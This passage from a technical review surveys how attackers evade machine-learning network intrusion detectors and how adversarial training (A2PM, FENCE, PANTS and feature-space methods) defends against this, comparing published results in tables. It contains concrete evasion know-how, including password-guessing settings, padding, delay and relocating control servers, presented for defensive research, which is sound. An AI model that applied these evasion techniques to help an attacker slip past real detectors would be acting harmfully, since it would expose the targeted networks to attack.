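Verkerken and colleagues call this kind of change a host-space perturbation, in which the attacker pursues the same goal from the same machines by running different commands. The definition excludes edits to recorded packets and flow records, because an attacker with an ordinary account on one machine cannot reach the router or the extraction software. They collected 316 papers, examined 201 by hand, and found none that clearly tested host-space perturbations. Only 12 of the 201 recorded new network traffic.

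They then trained five kinds of model on one version of the password guessing and tested them on the other. Every model caught at least 99% of the flows from the version it had trained on, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The table shows the share of flows from the other version that each model caught.

| Training data and test | Decision tree | Random forest | Boosted trees | Support vector machine | Neural network |
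|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, several guesses; tested on one | 22% | 49% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| CIC-IDS2017, all attacks; tested on one | 21% | 7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, several guesses; tested on one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Smart home, several guesses; tested on one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Smart home, one guess; tested on several | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

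The attacker needs no extra privileges for this, but each guess requires a new connection with its own handshake and key exchange. Evasion is not guaranteed, and an attacker who cannot see the verdicts has no way to know which version will pass. Training on a wider range of attacks did not help either. The boosted trees went from catching 99% to catching almost nothing.

The unfamiliar traffic in the benchmark tests came from a network simulator, so the simulator, rather than the new setting, might explain the models' results. A further experiment makes this unlikely for most models. Verkerken and colleagues simulated the familiar version of the traffic under 24 combinations of delay, packet loss, corruption and duplication, and all but one of the models still caught between 73% and 99% of it. The random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 caught none, so its 0% in the table may partly reflect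 the simulation.

In the same experiment, changing delay and loss on the attacking machine required administrator rights, and it usually evaded detection less well than changing one setting of the guessing tool. Changing that setting or switching to either of two other guessing tools required no extra rights. With one of those two tools, three of the five models caught less than 2.2% of the flows on both benchmarks, while the other two models caught more than 89%. An estimate of the attacker's effort that counts only padding and delay would miss these easier options.

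Such changes are hard to reproduce by editing records. Because one connection can carry six guesses, the researchers multiplied the packet and byte counts of single-guess flows by six, or divided those of several-guess flows by six, and updated the dependent features to match. Three of the five models detected none of these invented flows, although they had detected nearly all the real ones. The actual increase in forward packets was only 60%, probably because each connection performs the handshake and key exchange once, regardless of the number of guesses.

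When Verkerken and colleagues added flows from the missed version to the training data, detection of that version rose above 99.9%. They warn that this protects only against versions the defender thought to include.

### The attacker's own server

When malware reports to a server that the attacker runs, the attacker programs both ends of the connection and can choose the reply sizes, the reply timing, the server's TTL, and the destination address and port. elShehaby and Matrawy score the destination address and port as 0 because changing them would stop the traffic from reaching its service. That reasoning is sound for an attack on a victim's web server, but an attacker can move a control server to any address and port that the malware knows about.

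The next table recalculates the Perturb-ability Score for this case. It sets the function and access parts to 1, leaves the rest of the formula unchanged, and assumes that each feature is uncorrelated with the others. It includes a region feature with ten possible values because the defended models receive a region instead of the destination address.

| Feature | Score when the victim runs the server | Score when the attacker runs the server |
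|---|---|---|
| Destination port | 0 | 1.00 |
| Destination region | 0 | 0.88 |
| Largest backward packet | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mean backward packet size | 0 | 0.87 |

All four features move from the low class to the high class. A detector restricted to the low class would therefore rely on values that a botnet operator can choose. The padding test on real malware recordings doesn't settle this, because the attack did not move a control server or change the number or timing of its replies. The researchers also removed addresses before training, so the test could not show how much protection a destination address gives.

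To change the replies, the attacker still has to reprogram the server as well as the malware. Moving the server requires a new host and a way to tell the infected machines about it. Most of this effort is one-off, whereas padding uses bandwidth on every flow.

A few features remain hard for the attacker to change because they depend on the attacker's purpose or on the network. Malware that steals a gigabyte has to send a gigabyte, minus whatever compression saves, though it can spread the data over many flows. UNSW-NB15 records how long a TCP connection takes to set up. The attacker's server can lengthen this time by answering late but cannot make it shorter than the packets' travel time.

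One intrusion can involve several of these cases. An attacker might guess the password of an internal server and then have the captured machine contact a control server outside. A detector at the network border can usually identify which side of a flow belongs to its own network. It could use one set of features for flows that arrive at the organisation's servers and a more restrictive set for flows that leave for unknown servers. A single score per feature does not account for the flow's direction.

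### Ratios, rates and side effects

As the example flow showed, ratios and rates move even when the server's replies stay the same. If F is the number of forward bytes, B the number of backward bytes and T the duration, then

ratio = B/F, total rate = (F + B)/T, backward rate = B/T.

The attacker controls F and can lengthen T, but raising the ratio or the total rate is harder than lowering it. In the example flow, B is 4,000 bytes and the ratio is 4.0. The attacker can halve the ratio by sending another 1,000 forward bytes, but doubling it would require the client to do the same job with 500 forward bytes, half as many as before. The attacker can halve the total rate of 2,500 bytes per second by stretching the flow from 2.0 to 4.0 seconds, but doubling it within the original 2.0 seconds would take 5,000 bytes of padding, five times what the client first sent.

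These linked changes can also hinder the attacker. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* credits Pierazzi and colleagues with the term "side-effect features" for features that change unintentionally when someone modifies a real object to alter another feature. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that such changes are unpredictable and may undo the evasion. This makes it hard for an attacker to reach a precise target in feature space. It mattered less in the password-guessing experiment, where the attacker had no such target and large side effects made the traffic unfamiliar to the models.

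### Whether the surviving features detect attacks

A feature that resists manipulation is useful only if it also separates attacks from benign traffic outside the laboratory. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a study of encrypted traffic classification, describes shortcut learning, in which a model relies on patterns that happen to predict the label in its training data. Such a model does well on new data from the same source but poorly elsewhere. The study's examples include network addresses, which become unreliable when networks assign them dynamically.

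Choosing features because they are hard for an attacker to control may increase this risk. Attackers have difficulty changing features that are determined by the network's machines, services and layout, but in a staged recording those same features can reveal which machine played the attacker.

TTL is the clearest example. Operating systems start the counter at fixed values, commonly 64 or 128, so its value on arrival hints at which machine sent the packet. According to *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, different machines generated the benign and attack traffic in UNSW-NB15, so a model trained on a flow version of the dataset can learn to tell the two apart by TTL. The study tested how well a single threshold on each feature predicted the label, removed the features that predicted it too well, and repeated the test. This flagged the two TTL features first and then four packet-length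 features, leaving 32 for the detector.

A feature can score high in this kind of audit without being a shortcut, since a good feature may also predict the label on its own. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), which presents a platform for collecting network data, describes four models that relied almost entirely on TTL to separate benign from malicious flows. The researchers then inspected the campus network where the traffic was recorded and found that nearly all the machines producing benign traffic had the same TTL, because the network was flat. They changed how they collected the data to remove this shortcut, but could not rule out others.

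Addresses and times can also reveal the label. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) audited a benchmark for connected devices. In six of its attack categories, one machine sent 99.5% of the 680,865 attack flows. The benchmark's creators had also recorded each type of attack in its own time window, so a timestamp was enough to identify it. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), which analyses a dataset for recognising applications in encrypted traffic, raises a similar concern about ports. In that dataset, the source port, destination port and protocol together may encode the application without any information about its content.

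elShehaby and Matrawy took precautions against some of these problems, such as dropping timestamps and replacing addresses with regions. A region can still identify a machine, though, if the attack flows in a recording all go to one region. Their UNSW-NB15 results also have a suspicious regularity. With only low-class features, three of the four models reached an accuracy of 0.9879, and the support vector machine had the same accuracy, precision and recall as it did with every feature. Different models that perform so similarly may be relying on the same few strong features. The dataset records TTL in both directions, plus a category built from TTL ranges, so TTL is a plausible candidate, but nobody has shown that it explains these particular results.

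Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, acknowledges that intrusion datasets have poor diversity and unclear labels. Matrawy explains in the slides that the aim was to compare models that use all the features with models that use fewer, not to evaluate the datasets. That comparison can mislead if both feature sets contain a shortcut, because removing the other features would then appear not to harm detection. A better test would first remove the suspected shortcuts from both feature sets, then measure detection on traffic from another network.

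### Features that depend on other connections

Cross-flow features offer some protection that features of a single flow cannot. UNSW-NB15, for example, includes a count of how many of the latest 100 connections went to the same destination. The Perturb-ability Score can rate such a count as out of reach because the attacker cannot edit other people's connections. But the attacker's own connections still add to the count, so the protection depends on how much the attacker must give up to keep it low.

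Suppose an attacker makes 60 password guesses while other users open 40 connections to other servers. With six guesses per connection, the attacker opens 10 connections, or 20 out of every 100. With one guess per connection, the setting that fooled most of the flow-based models, the attacker opens 60 out of every 100, which triples the count. To bring it back to 20 with that setting, the attacker could make only 10 guesses in the same period, one sixth of the original speed. Padding the packets would not change the count.

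Verkerken and colleagues suggest something similar for detectors that analyse a graph of which machines contact one another. Both versions of the password guessing involve the same two machines, so the graph should not change. They did not test this, and they note that an attacker who expects such a detector could alter the graph by contacting more machines. Each additional contact would create another flow for the detector to examine.

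Reputation data and name lookups add information from outside the connection, so malware can't change a destination address's poor reputation by padding or delaying its packets. But an attacker who runs the server can move it to an address with no history and register a new name for it. The protection then depends on how the detector treats unknown destinations. A detector that raises an alarm for every new destination will also flag new services that legitimate users start to visit.

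## Training on manipulated traffic that could really be sent

Even after careful feature selection, a learned detector usually keeps some features that an attacker can change. Adversarial training leaves those features in the model. The defender manipulates malicious flows from the training data, keeps their correct label, and trains the model on them together with the original traffic, so that it learns to recognise attacks with or without padding or delay. Han and colleagues found that this did little to protect Kitsune, but they trained on feature records that did not have to correspond to real traffic. Other researchers have tried to generate examples that obey the limits of real traffic, using methods that range from random edits within plausible limits to a search over the sizes and times of individual packets.

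### The training objective

Let t be the packets of one flow, y its correct label, and φ(t) the record that the extraction software computes from it. The loss L(θ, φ(t), y) measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about that record. For a malicious flow, a common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to "malicious". Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over the n training flows. Adversarial training replaces each flow's loss with the largest loss among its allowed variants:

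choose θ to minimise (1/n) × Σ max L(θ, φ(t′), y),

where the sum runs over the training flows t, and the maximum runs over every t′ in A(t). The set A(t) holds all the packet sequences an attacker could send in place of t while the attack still works, including t itself. For a benign flow it holds only t, because ordinary users don't try to evade the detector.

Suppose A(t) has three members: the original flow, a padded version and a delayed version. The model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20 of being malicious, so the losses are 0.05, 0.36 and 1.61. The objective is the largest loss, 1.61, because an attacker who finds the delayed version will send it. Training on randomly chosen variants instead lowers the average loss, here 0.67, which can be low even when one variant still evades detection.

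Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a realistic detector, because A(t) is too large to search exhaustively and the worst variant can change whenever θ does. In practice, a generator searches for variants with a high loss, and training then adjusts θ to lower the loss on those variants.

### Why traffic is harder than images

Much of the research on adversarial training deals with images, and it usually generates the altered images with projected gradient descent. This method calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips any pixel that has moved too far from its original value, and repeats. It works because the pixels go straight into the model and each can go up or down independently of the others.

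Attacks designed for images do not carry over directly to network flows, because the step that extracts features from traffic has no gradient or inverse, and the features depend on one another. Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, point out that an image-style attack may make the minimum gap between packets larger than the maximum. It may also lower both the duration and the packet rate of a flow, which implies fewer packets than the original contained, so an attacker who can only add packets could not send it. Most changes to traffic are similarly limited to one direction, whereas image methods let values rise or fall by the same amount.

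### A2PM: random changes within learned patterns

The Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method, or A2PM, comes from Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*. It edits feature records and limits the edits to values that the same type of attack has shown before:

1. It sorts the malicious records by class, such as Slowloris or password guessing.
2. For each class, it notes the minimum m and maximum M of every numerical feature, and every combination of values that the categorical features take.
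3. It changes each numerical feature with a probability of 0.6, by adding or subtracting ε × (M − m), where ε is a random number between 0.1 and 0.3. It then clips the result to the range from m to M.
4. With a probability of 0.4, it swaps the categorical values for another combination from the same class, while keeping the port and protocol fixed.

For example, if the flows of a class last between 10 and 110 seconds, step 3 changes a duration by 10 to 30 seconds. The method needs no gradient, so it works with decision trees as well as neural networks. When used as an attack, it repeats the edits over many rounds.

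The learned ranges keep a record typical of its class, but they don't make its values consistent with each other. Vitorino and colleagues present an edited Slowloris record as realistic. The original flow had 9 packets. In the edited record, the duration and packet rate imply about 5 packets, while the duration and mean gap imply about 7, so no single flow could have all three values.

Vitorino and colleagues tested the method on two days of CIC-IDS2017 and on two captures from IoT-23, a collection of malware traffic from connected devices. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each dataset, with and without an added A2PM variant of each malicious flow, and then attacked all the models for up to 50 rounds. On CIC-IDS2017, both ordinary models identified over 99% of malicious flows before the attack and very few after it. The adversarially trained forest stayed at 99.91% throughout.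 On IoT-23, the ordinary forest levelled off at about 86%, while the adversarially trained forest stayed above 99%. Many manipulated flows still got past the neural network.

These tests favour the defence because A2PM generated both the training examples and the attacks. The 99.91% shows that the forest learned to handle A2PM's edits, but an attacker has no reason to use only those.

### The enterprise benchmark

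Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024) later reported less favourable results with the same generator in *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*. They compared four kinds of tree-based model on three datasets, using 24 timing features. They again added one simple variant of each malicious flow to the training data, with the same variants for all four models. They tailored the attacks to each model and ran them for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the share of malicious flows caught, from the worst model to the best.

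| Dataset | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 88–89% | under 0.1% | 74–78% | 60–77% |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 99.8–99.9% | 0.01–0.1% | 99.2–99.9% | 86–99.6% |
| HIKARI21 | 72% | 0.01–15% | 72% | 16–69% |

Adversarial training helped in every case, though it helped some models more than others. On HIKARI21, the random forest still caught 69% of malicious flows under attack, only slightly below its normal rate, while the detection rate of one of the boosted models fell from 72% to 16%. This may be partly because each model trained on one random variant per flow, which represents the average case, and then faced the worst case, an attacker who kept trying variants until one evaded detection.

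The paper interprets two of its results too favourably. On HIKARI21, one model without adversarial training detected only 14.9% of the malicious flows. The paper infers that the model detected more than half of the manipulated flows because its precision under attack stayed at 98.8%, but precision does not account for missed attacks.

On the original CIC-IDS2017 dataset, the models' detection rates for unmanipulated attacks fell by 11 to 14 percentage points after adversarial training, although the paper concludes that the training did not harm performance on regular traffic. False-positive rates also fell, from about 3% to under 0.4%, so the models were raising fewer alarms overall. An operator can get the same trade-off by raising the alarm threshold of an ordinary model. On the corrected dataset, detection fell by less than one point, which suggests that errors in the original records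 caused much of the larger drop.

The choice of features also mattered. A2PM training had raised detection under attack on CIC-IDS2017 to 96–98% with the 26 consensus features, compared with 60–77% here with timing features.

### FENCE: repairing dependent features at every step

A2PM picks its changes at random. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, use the model's gradient to choose them, and repair the record after each change so that its features stay consistent:

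1. Calculate the gradient for every feature the attacker can change, and select the feature with the largest one.
2. If that feature belongs to a family of dependent features, change the family's representative, such as the number of packets sent.
3. Recompute the rest of the family. Totals, minima and maxima must match the new value, and ratios such as bytes per packet must stay within the range that real traffic permits.
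4. If the record has now moved further from the original than the attack allows, halve the change and try again.
5. Repeat until the model classifies the record as benign or the attack runs out of steps.

The repair has to happen during the search. Chernikova and Oprea also ran a standard image attack and repaired its results afterwards. On their second task, recognising malicious web domains, this succeeded on only 2 of 412 examples, while FENCE succeeded on 98.3% of them.

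The first task was botnet detection with CTU-13. The detector, a neural network, classified summaries of a machine's connections on 17 common ports over a time window, rather than single flows. Each summary had 756 features, of which the attacker could change 432. The attacker could only add connections, so the original malicious traffic stayed intact. The model was trained on two recordings of the Neris botnet and detected 397 of 407 malicious samples in a third recording. FENCE evaded it in up to 99% of cases, and at the larger distances it added at most 12 connections.

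Even when the numbers are consistent, the traffic may be impossible to send. For simplicity, Chernikova and Oprea assume that the attacker's server doesn't answer the added connections, and one of their examples shows 87 large packets sent over TCP with no reply. Normal TCP software sends data only after the other side has responded to the opening packet. An attacker could make the server answer, but the replies would change the backward features, which Chernikova and Oprea assume are zero.

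Chernikova and Oprea tested adversarial training on the domain classifier, not on botnet traffic. It reduced FENCE's success rate from 98.3% to 16.5% without making the model noticeably worse at separating ordinary malicious and benign domains. The result is promising for data with tied features, but it comes from a different kind of detector, and FENCE again generated both the training examples and the test attacks.

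On the same task and at the same distance, FENCE's guided search succeeded in 98.3% of cases, while an attack that picked both the features and the size of each change at random succeeded in 57%. A defender who trained only on random changes would probably have missed many of the variants that FENCE found.

### PANTS: searching for packets that obey the rules

A2PM and FENCE work on feature records, whereas Jin and Apostolaki's system, PANTS, produces packet sequences. It combines an attack on the model with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or reports that there are none.

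1. PANTS extracts the flow's features and attacks the model in feature space, which yields a target record.
2. It ranks the features by how far the attack moved them, on the assumption that the largest changes do most to fool the model.
3. It writes the traffic rules as conditions on the size and timing of each packet, adds the target value of the top-ranked feature, and runs the solver.
4. If the solver finds a packet sequence, PANTS keeps that target and adds the next one. If there is no solution, it drops the target and moves on.
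5. It extracts the features of every sequence it has found and checks the model's verdict.

PANTS can drop targets but always keeps the traffic rules, so every sequence it returns follows them. Whether the attack would still work depends on how well the rules describe the attack.

The example flow shows how this plays out. Its client sends 10 packets of 100 bytes over 2.0 seconds, and we assume equal gaps of 0.22 seconds. Jin and Apostolaki's limits for an attacker at one end of a connection allow a total delay of 20% of the duration, which is 0.4 seconds here, and padding on 20% of packets, which we take to mean 2 of the client's 10. No packet may exceed 1,500 bytes. Their attacker can also inject up to 20 packets, which we leave out. If aᵢ is the padding and dᵢ the delay added to packet i, the rules are

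aᵢ ≥ 0, dᵢ ≥ 0, 100 + aᵢ ≤ 1,500, Σ dᵢ ≤ 0.4, and at most two of the aᵢ are above zero.

Suppose the attack in feature space has produced three targets, listed in order of rank.

| Target | What it requires | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forward packet size of 300 bytes | 2,000 bytes of padding | Possible, with 1,000 bytes on each of two packets |
| Mean forward gap of 0.30 s | 0.7 s of delay | Impossible, so PANTS drops this target |
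| Longest forward gap of 0.50 s | 0.28 s of delay in one gap | Possible |

The resulting flow has 3,000 forward bytes and lasts 2.28 seconds. If the server's replies stay the same, the backward-to-forward byte ratio falls from 4.0 to 1.33, and the total rate rises from 2,500 to about 3,070 bytes per second. Both values are calculated from the packets, so the values in the record must be consistent with each other. If the model classifies this flow as benign, the flow becomes a training example labelled "malicious". Jin and Apostolaki also keep the sequences that fail to fool the model, because these lie close to the boundary between the classes and help to place it more precisely. After retraining, they attack the new model and repeat the process.

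### What the 52.7% measures

Jin and Apostolaki report that PANTS makes models 52.7% more robust without sacrificing accuracy. This figure comes from three tasks: recognising traffic from virtual private networks (8,577 flows), identifying mobile apps (7,134 flows) and estimating the quality of video calls (37,274 samples). None of these is intrusion detection. Jin and Apostolaki trained four kinds of model for each task: a plain neural network, a random forest, a transformer and a convolutional network. An attack succeeded if it caused any misclassification while obeying the traffic rules.

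PANTS was compared with two earlier attacks. Amoeba learns by trial and error how to alter each packet, and BAP trains a second neural network to generate the changes. The table shows the average improvement in robustness, depending on which attack generated the training examples and which then tested the model.

| Training examples from | Tested with PANTS | Tested with Amoeba | Tested with BAP | Mean |
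|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 57.65% | 49.98% | 50.52% | 52.72% |
| Amoeba | 20.89% | 36.89% | 7.50% | 21.76% |

The percentages must be relative reductions in attack success. BAP's median success rate started at only 10.31%, so it could hardly have fallen by an average of 50 percentage points. After a relative reduction of 52.7%, an attack that had succeeded 40% of the time would still succeed about 19% of the time.

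The result is more convincing than those for A2PM and FENCE because Jin and Apostolaki tested the models against attacks other than the one used in training, and retrained Amoeba from scratch against each improved model. To check whether any extra data would have helped as much, they also trained on synthetic traffic that imitated the original flows but was not designed to fool the model, and this barely improved robustness.

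The claim about accuracy is roughly right. The lowest accuracy among the models fell from 89.0% to 86.0% for virtual private networks and from 76.7% to 74.0% for apps, and rose slightly for video quality. A loss of three points could matter more for an intrusion detector, because even a small increase in the false-alarm rate affects many benign flows.

The improvement also extended to attackers not used in training. Jin and Apostolaki tested two app classifiers against 16 attackers with different limits and different knowledge of the model. One could delay, pad and inject twice as much as the attacker used in training, and could also split packets. Against this attacker, the plain neural network was 72% more robust after adversarial training. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that the training steers a model away from coincidental patterns and towards features that really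 distinguish the classes.

### What it costs to generate the examples

A2PM generates 10 examples in 1.7 milliseconds on CIC-IDS2017. PANTS averages about 1.7 examples per second, and only about 0.3 for some models when the attacker sits inside the network path and can only delay packets. The training data in the A2PM study contained about 186,000 malicious flows from CIC-IDS2017. At these rates, generating one variant of each flow would take A2PM about half a minute and PANTS about 30 hours, or a week at its slower speed. The two studies used different hardware, but that cannot explain a difference of more than a thousandfold.

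One variant per flow may also be too few. Jin and Apostolaki generated between 1.16 and 180 variants per original sample, depending on the task, model and attacker. PANTS would need more than seven months to generate 180 variants for each of the 186,000 flows, though the work could easily be split among many machines. FENCE is slow too. Adversarial training of the domain classifier, on a training set with 1,230 malicious domains, took 11 passes through the data at about seven hours each.

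Injected packets are the main reason a solver struggles, because each combination of positions needs a separate run. For a flow of k packets and up to j injected ones, the number of runs is

Σ C(m + k, m), summed from m = 0 to j,

where C(m + k, m) is the number of ways to place m injected packets among k originals. With the 18 packets of the example flow, two injected packets would need 210 runs, and the full allowance of 20 would need about 69 billion. PANTS avoids this by cutting a flow into chunks and injecting packets only at the end of each chunk. It also splits flows that take the solver too long, and then no longer enforces every target for the flow as a whole. These shortcuts make the method usable, at the price of leaving some allowed variants unexplored.

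Jin and Apostolaki consider the speed practical because operators rarely retrain such models. An operator who retrains whenever a new type of attack appears would have to spend that time more often. The examples may be partly reusable, since most examples that fooled one app classifier also fooled the others more than half the time.

### The variants that training misses

Let G(t) be the variants that a generator finds for flow t. If they all belong to A(t), then

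max over G(t) of L ≤ max over A(t) of L.

Training lowers the left side of this inequality, but an attacker cares about the right side, and the method does not limit the gap between them. A model can therefore reach a very low training loss and still be easy to evade with a variant that the generator never produced.

*Adversarial Training per ML-NIDS in Problem Space*, Manocchia's 2025–26 master's thesis, measured this gap with real packets. Manocchia padded the TCP packets of recorded botnet traffic from CTU-13 before extracting the flow records, so the features stayed consistent automatically. Manocchia used 14 kinds of padding, made up of 11 fixed sizes from 1 to 1,024 bytes and three random ranges. For each of three botnets, a random forest was trained on each kind of padding and tested on all 14. The table shows the average share of padded malicious flows that models using the basic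 feature set detected.

| Padding in the training data | Murlo | Neris | Virut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 50% | 47% |
| One fixed size (average of 11 models) | 52% | 57% | 60% |
| Random, 100–1,024 bytes | 87% | 71% | 76% |
| Random, 1–1,500 bytes | 88% | 75% | 76% |

Detection of unpadded attacks changed by less than one percentage point on average. But models trained on one fixed padding size generalized poorly to other padding. The model trained on 8 bytes caught 97% of Murlo flows with 8 bytes of padding, but an average of 39% with the other kinds of padding, and none with some of them.

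Training with random padding helped only when the padding's range was wide enough. Manocchia tested the models trained with 1 to 100 bytes of padding against padding of 1 to 1,500 bytes. Detection was 8% for Murlo, 37% for Neris and 26% for Virut, compared with 4%, 34% and 19% for models with no adversarial training. Testing those models only on padding of up to 100 bytes would not have revealed this weakness.

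This seems to conflict with PANTS, whose models also resisted stronger attackers than those used in training. But the strongest attacker in the PANTS tests had about twice the training allowance, while Manocchia's wide range reached 15 times as far as the narrow one. PANTS also trains on several kinds of change at once and looks for those that fool the current model. A model can plausibly extend what it has learned to somewhat larger changes but not to much larger ones, although no study has compared the two methods on the same data.

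Manocchia's attacker chose the padding without seeing the detector's responses, which favours a defence based on random padding. An attacker who could learn from those responses might find the sizes at which the detector performs worst, and Manocchia lists this as an open question. There is some reason for concern from research on malicious program files, where Lucas and colleagues, whose work Manocchia reviews, found random changes ineffective as training data. Training on simplified versions of real attacks reduced the attackers' success rate from 90% to 5% in the best case.

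A generator can also miss variants because the defender has described A(t) too narrowly. The first manipulation of the example flow padded all 10 client packets by 50 bytes and added 0.9 seconds of delay. Both changes exceed the limits used in the PANTS example, so the manipulated flow would never appear in the training data, even though an attacker might accept the delay. Looser limits would include it, but they would also include flows in which the attack no longer works.

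Some evasions cannot be produced by editing a single flow. In Verkerken and colleagues' experiment, for example, the attacker spread password guesses over many connections, which a generator that only pads, delays or injects packets within a flow cannot do. To cover these evasions, the defender has to run the attack tools with different settings in a test network and train on the recorded traffic.

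## Whether training on impossible traffic protects against real traffic

Generating packet sequences that obey the rules of real traffic, as PANTS does, is slow. Many researchers instead train on edited feature records, which are much faster to make, without checking whether any packets could produce them. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) timed both approaches in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. An unconstrained botnet record took 0.12 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 seconds for FENCE, which keeps dependent features consistent. For Windows malware, the unconstrained method took 0.002 seconds per example, while the realistic one took 45 seconds because it had to modify a program and run it to check that it still worked.

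### The case for cheap examples

A generator of realistic traffic can miss variants that an attacker later finds. A defender can try to avoid this by training on a set that is deliberately too large. Let R(t) be the records that the extraction software computes from the packet sequences in A(t), and let B(t) be all records within some distance of the original, possible or not. If R(t) lies inside B(t), then

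max over R(t) of L ≤ max over B(t) of L.

A model with a low loss everywhere in B(t) therefore also has a low loss on every variant the attacker can send. Doan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, prove a version of this for malware. Any modified program that evades detection has a feature vector that also evades it, so if no such vector exists within the limits, no such program does either. They trained neural networks in feature space, using a dataset of more than 20 million programs, and report that the networks also resisted modified malware that still worked.

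The proof requires that the limits on B(t) be loose enough to include everything in R(t) and that the model resist every record in B(t). As with realizable examples, training alone does not establish the second condition.

### What a cheap training set leaves out

The fast gradient sign method is one of the cheapest generators. It moves every feature by the same step ε in the direction that raises the model's loss:

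x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Researchers usually scale the features first, so that ε is a fraction of each feature's standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviations in the dataset containing the example flow are 1,000 forward bytes, 2 seconds of duration and 2,000 total bytes per second. With ε = 0.3, the method might raise the flow's values to 1,300 forward bytes, 2.6 seconds and 3,100 bytes per second. No packets could produce this record, because 1,300 forward and 4,000 backward bytes over 2.6 seconds average 2,038 bytes per second, not 3,100.

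If the attacker inserts one 1,400-byte packet into the original flow, forward bytes rise from 1,000 to 2,400, a change of 1.4 standard deviations and almost five times the limit. The training set therefore cannot contain this record, which the attacker can send, even though it can contain the impossible one.

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) makes this objection to all defences that work within a distance in feature space. Its attack changes packet timing or inserts packets, in at most 10 steps per flow. The attack evaded six detectors with an average success rate above 96%, and its success rate stayed high against a defence that guarantees its verdict will not change within a limited distance. The paper applies the objection to adversarial training but does not test that case.

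Larger steps do not help if the generator holds fixed a feature that real traffic can change. In Verkerken and colleagues' experiment, a different way of guessing passwords also changed the backward features, which describe the server's side of the record. A training set generated without changing those features excludes this traffic at any ε. *PAD* (2023), a study of malware detection, also identifies side-effect features as a problem for training in feature space.

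A second objection is that the model would use capacity on regions where no traffic occurs, and might have to classify some records as malicious even though they look like ordinary benign flows. This is because the defender would have to raise ε to at least 1.4 to include the inserted packet, and the gradient sign method would then move every feature that far. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, found some support for this objection on Android malware. Training on realizable examples helped preserve accuracy on unmodified programs, but whether it improved robustness depended on the model, the features and the training settings.

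Giving each feature its own perturbation limit is a partial remedy. *Adversarial robustness with nonuniform perturbations* (2021) sets these limits according to how features correlate and how much they matter, and reports better robustness to real-world attacks in malware classification, credit risk prediction and spam detection.

The labels on altered traffic may also be wrong. Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, applied two popular attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They suggest that the detector's errors may come from distorting the classes of traffic rather than from a weakness in the detector. For example, if an edit removes the high packet rate that made a flow part of a flood, training the model to call the record malicious could teach it to raise false alarms.

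### Tests on text, botnets and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested how well training on unrealistic examples protects models against realistic attacks, using seven datasets from three domains. In each domain they hardened one model with unrealistic examples and another with the same number of realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack on both.

The text experiments used film reviews, tweets and news articles. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, alters characters, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The two realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.3% of those from TextFooler.

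To test botnet detection, they trained neural networks on recordings of three botnets from CTU-13. They generated unrealistic records with projected gradient descent and realistic ones with FENCE. Every FENCE record satisfied the known rules for the dataset, while no record from projected gradient descent did.

The malware detector was a random forest with 24,222 features. The realistic attack, AIMED, modifies Windows programs and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. The unrealistic examples came from projected gradient descent and from MoEvA2, a search method run both with and without rules about valid feature values.

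The table shows the share of manipulated examples that each model still classified correctly.

| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
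| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

In the text tasks, the unrealistic examples produced 12% to 31% of the improvement that TextFooler's own examples did. Against PWWS, which neither model was trained on, they produced 36% to 56%. In the malware task, the unrealistic examples made almost no difference.

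Dyrmishi and colleagues quadrupled the number of unrealistic examples for both text and malware, but the models never matched those hardened with realistic ones. They conclude that if a small number of unrealistic examples brings no improvement, a larger number won't either. Bostani and colleagues dispute that this is always true, because some of their Android detectors did benefit from more adversarial examples.

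Training the malware detector on examples from the constrained version of MoEvA2 left it slightly worse against AIMED, even though every example satisfied the known rules on features.

Projected gradient descent may be more effective than the malware result suggests. A random forest has no gradient, so the researchers computed the examples on a separate neural network and added them to the forest's training data. Doan and colleagues computed their examples against the network they were training, which could be one reason their malware detectors did better.

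### What made the botnet case favourable

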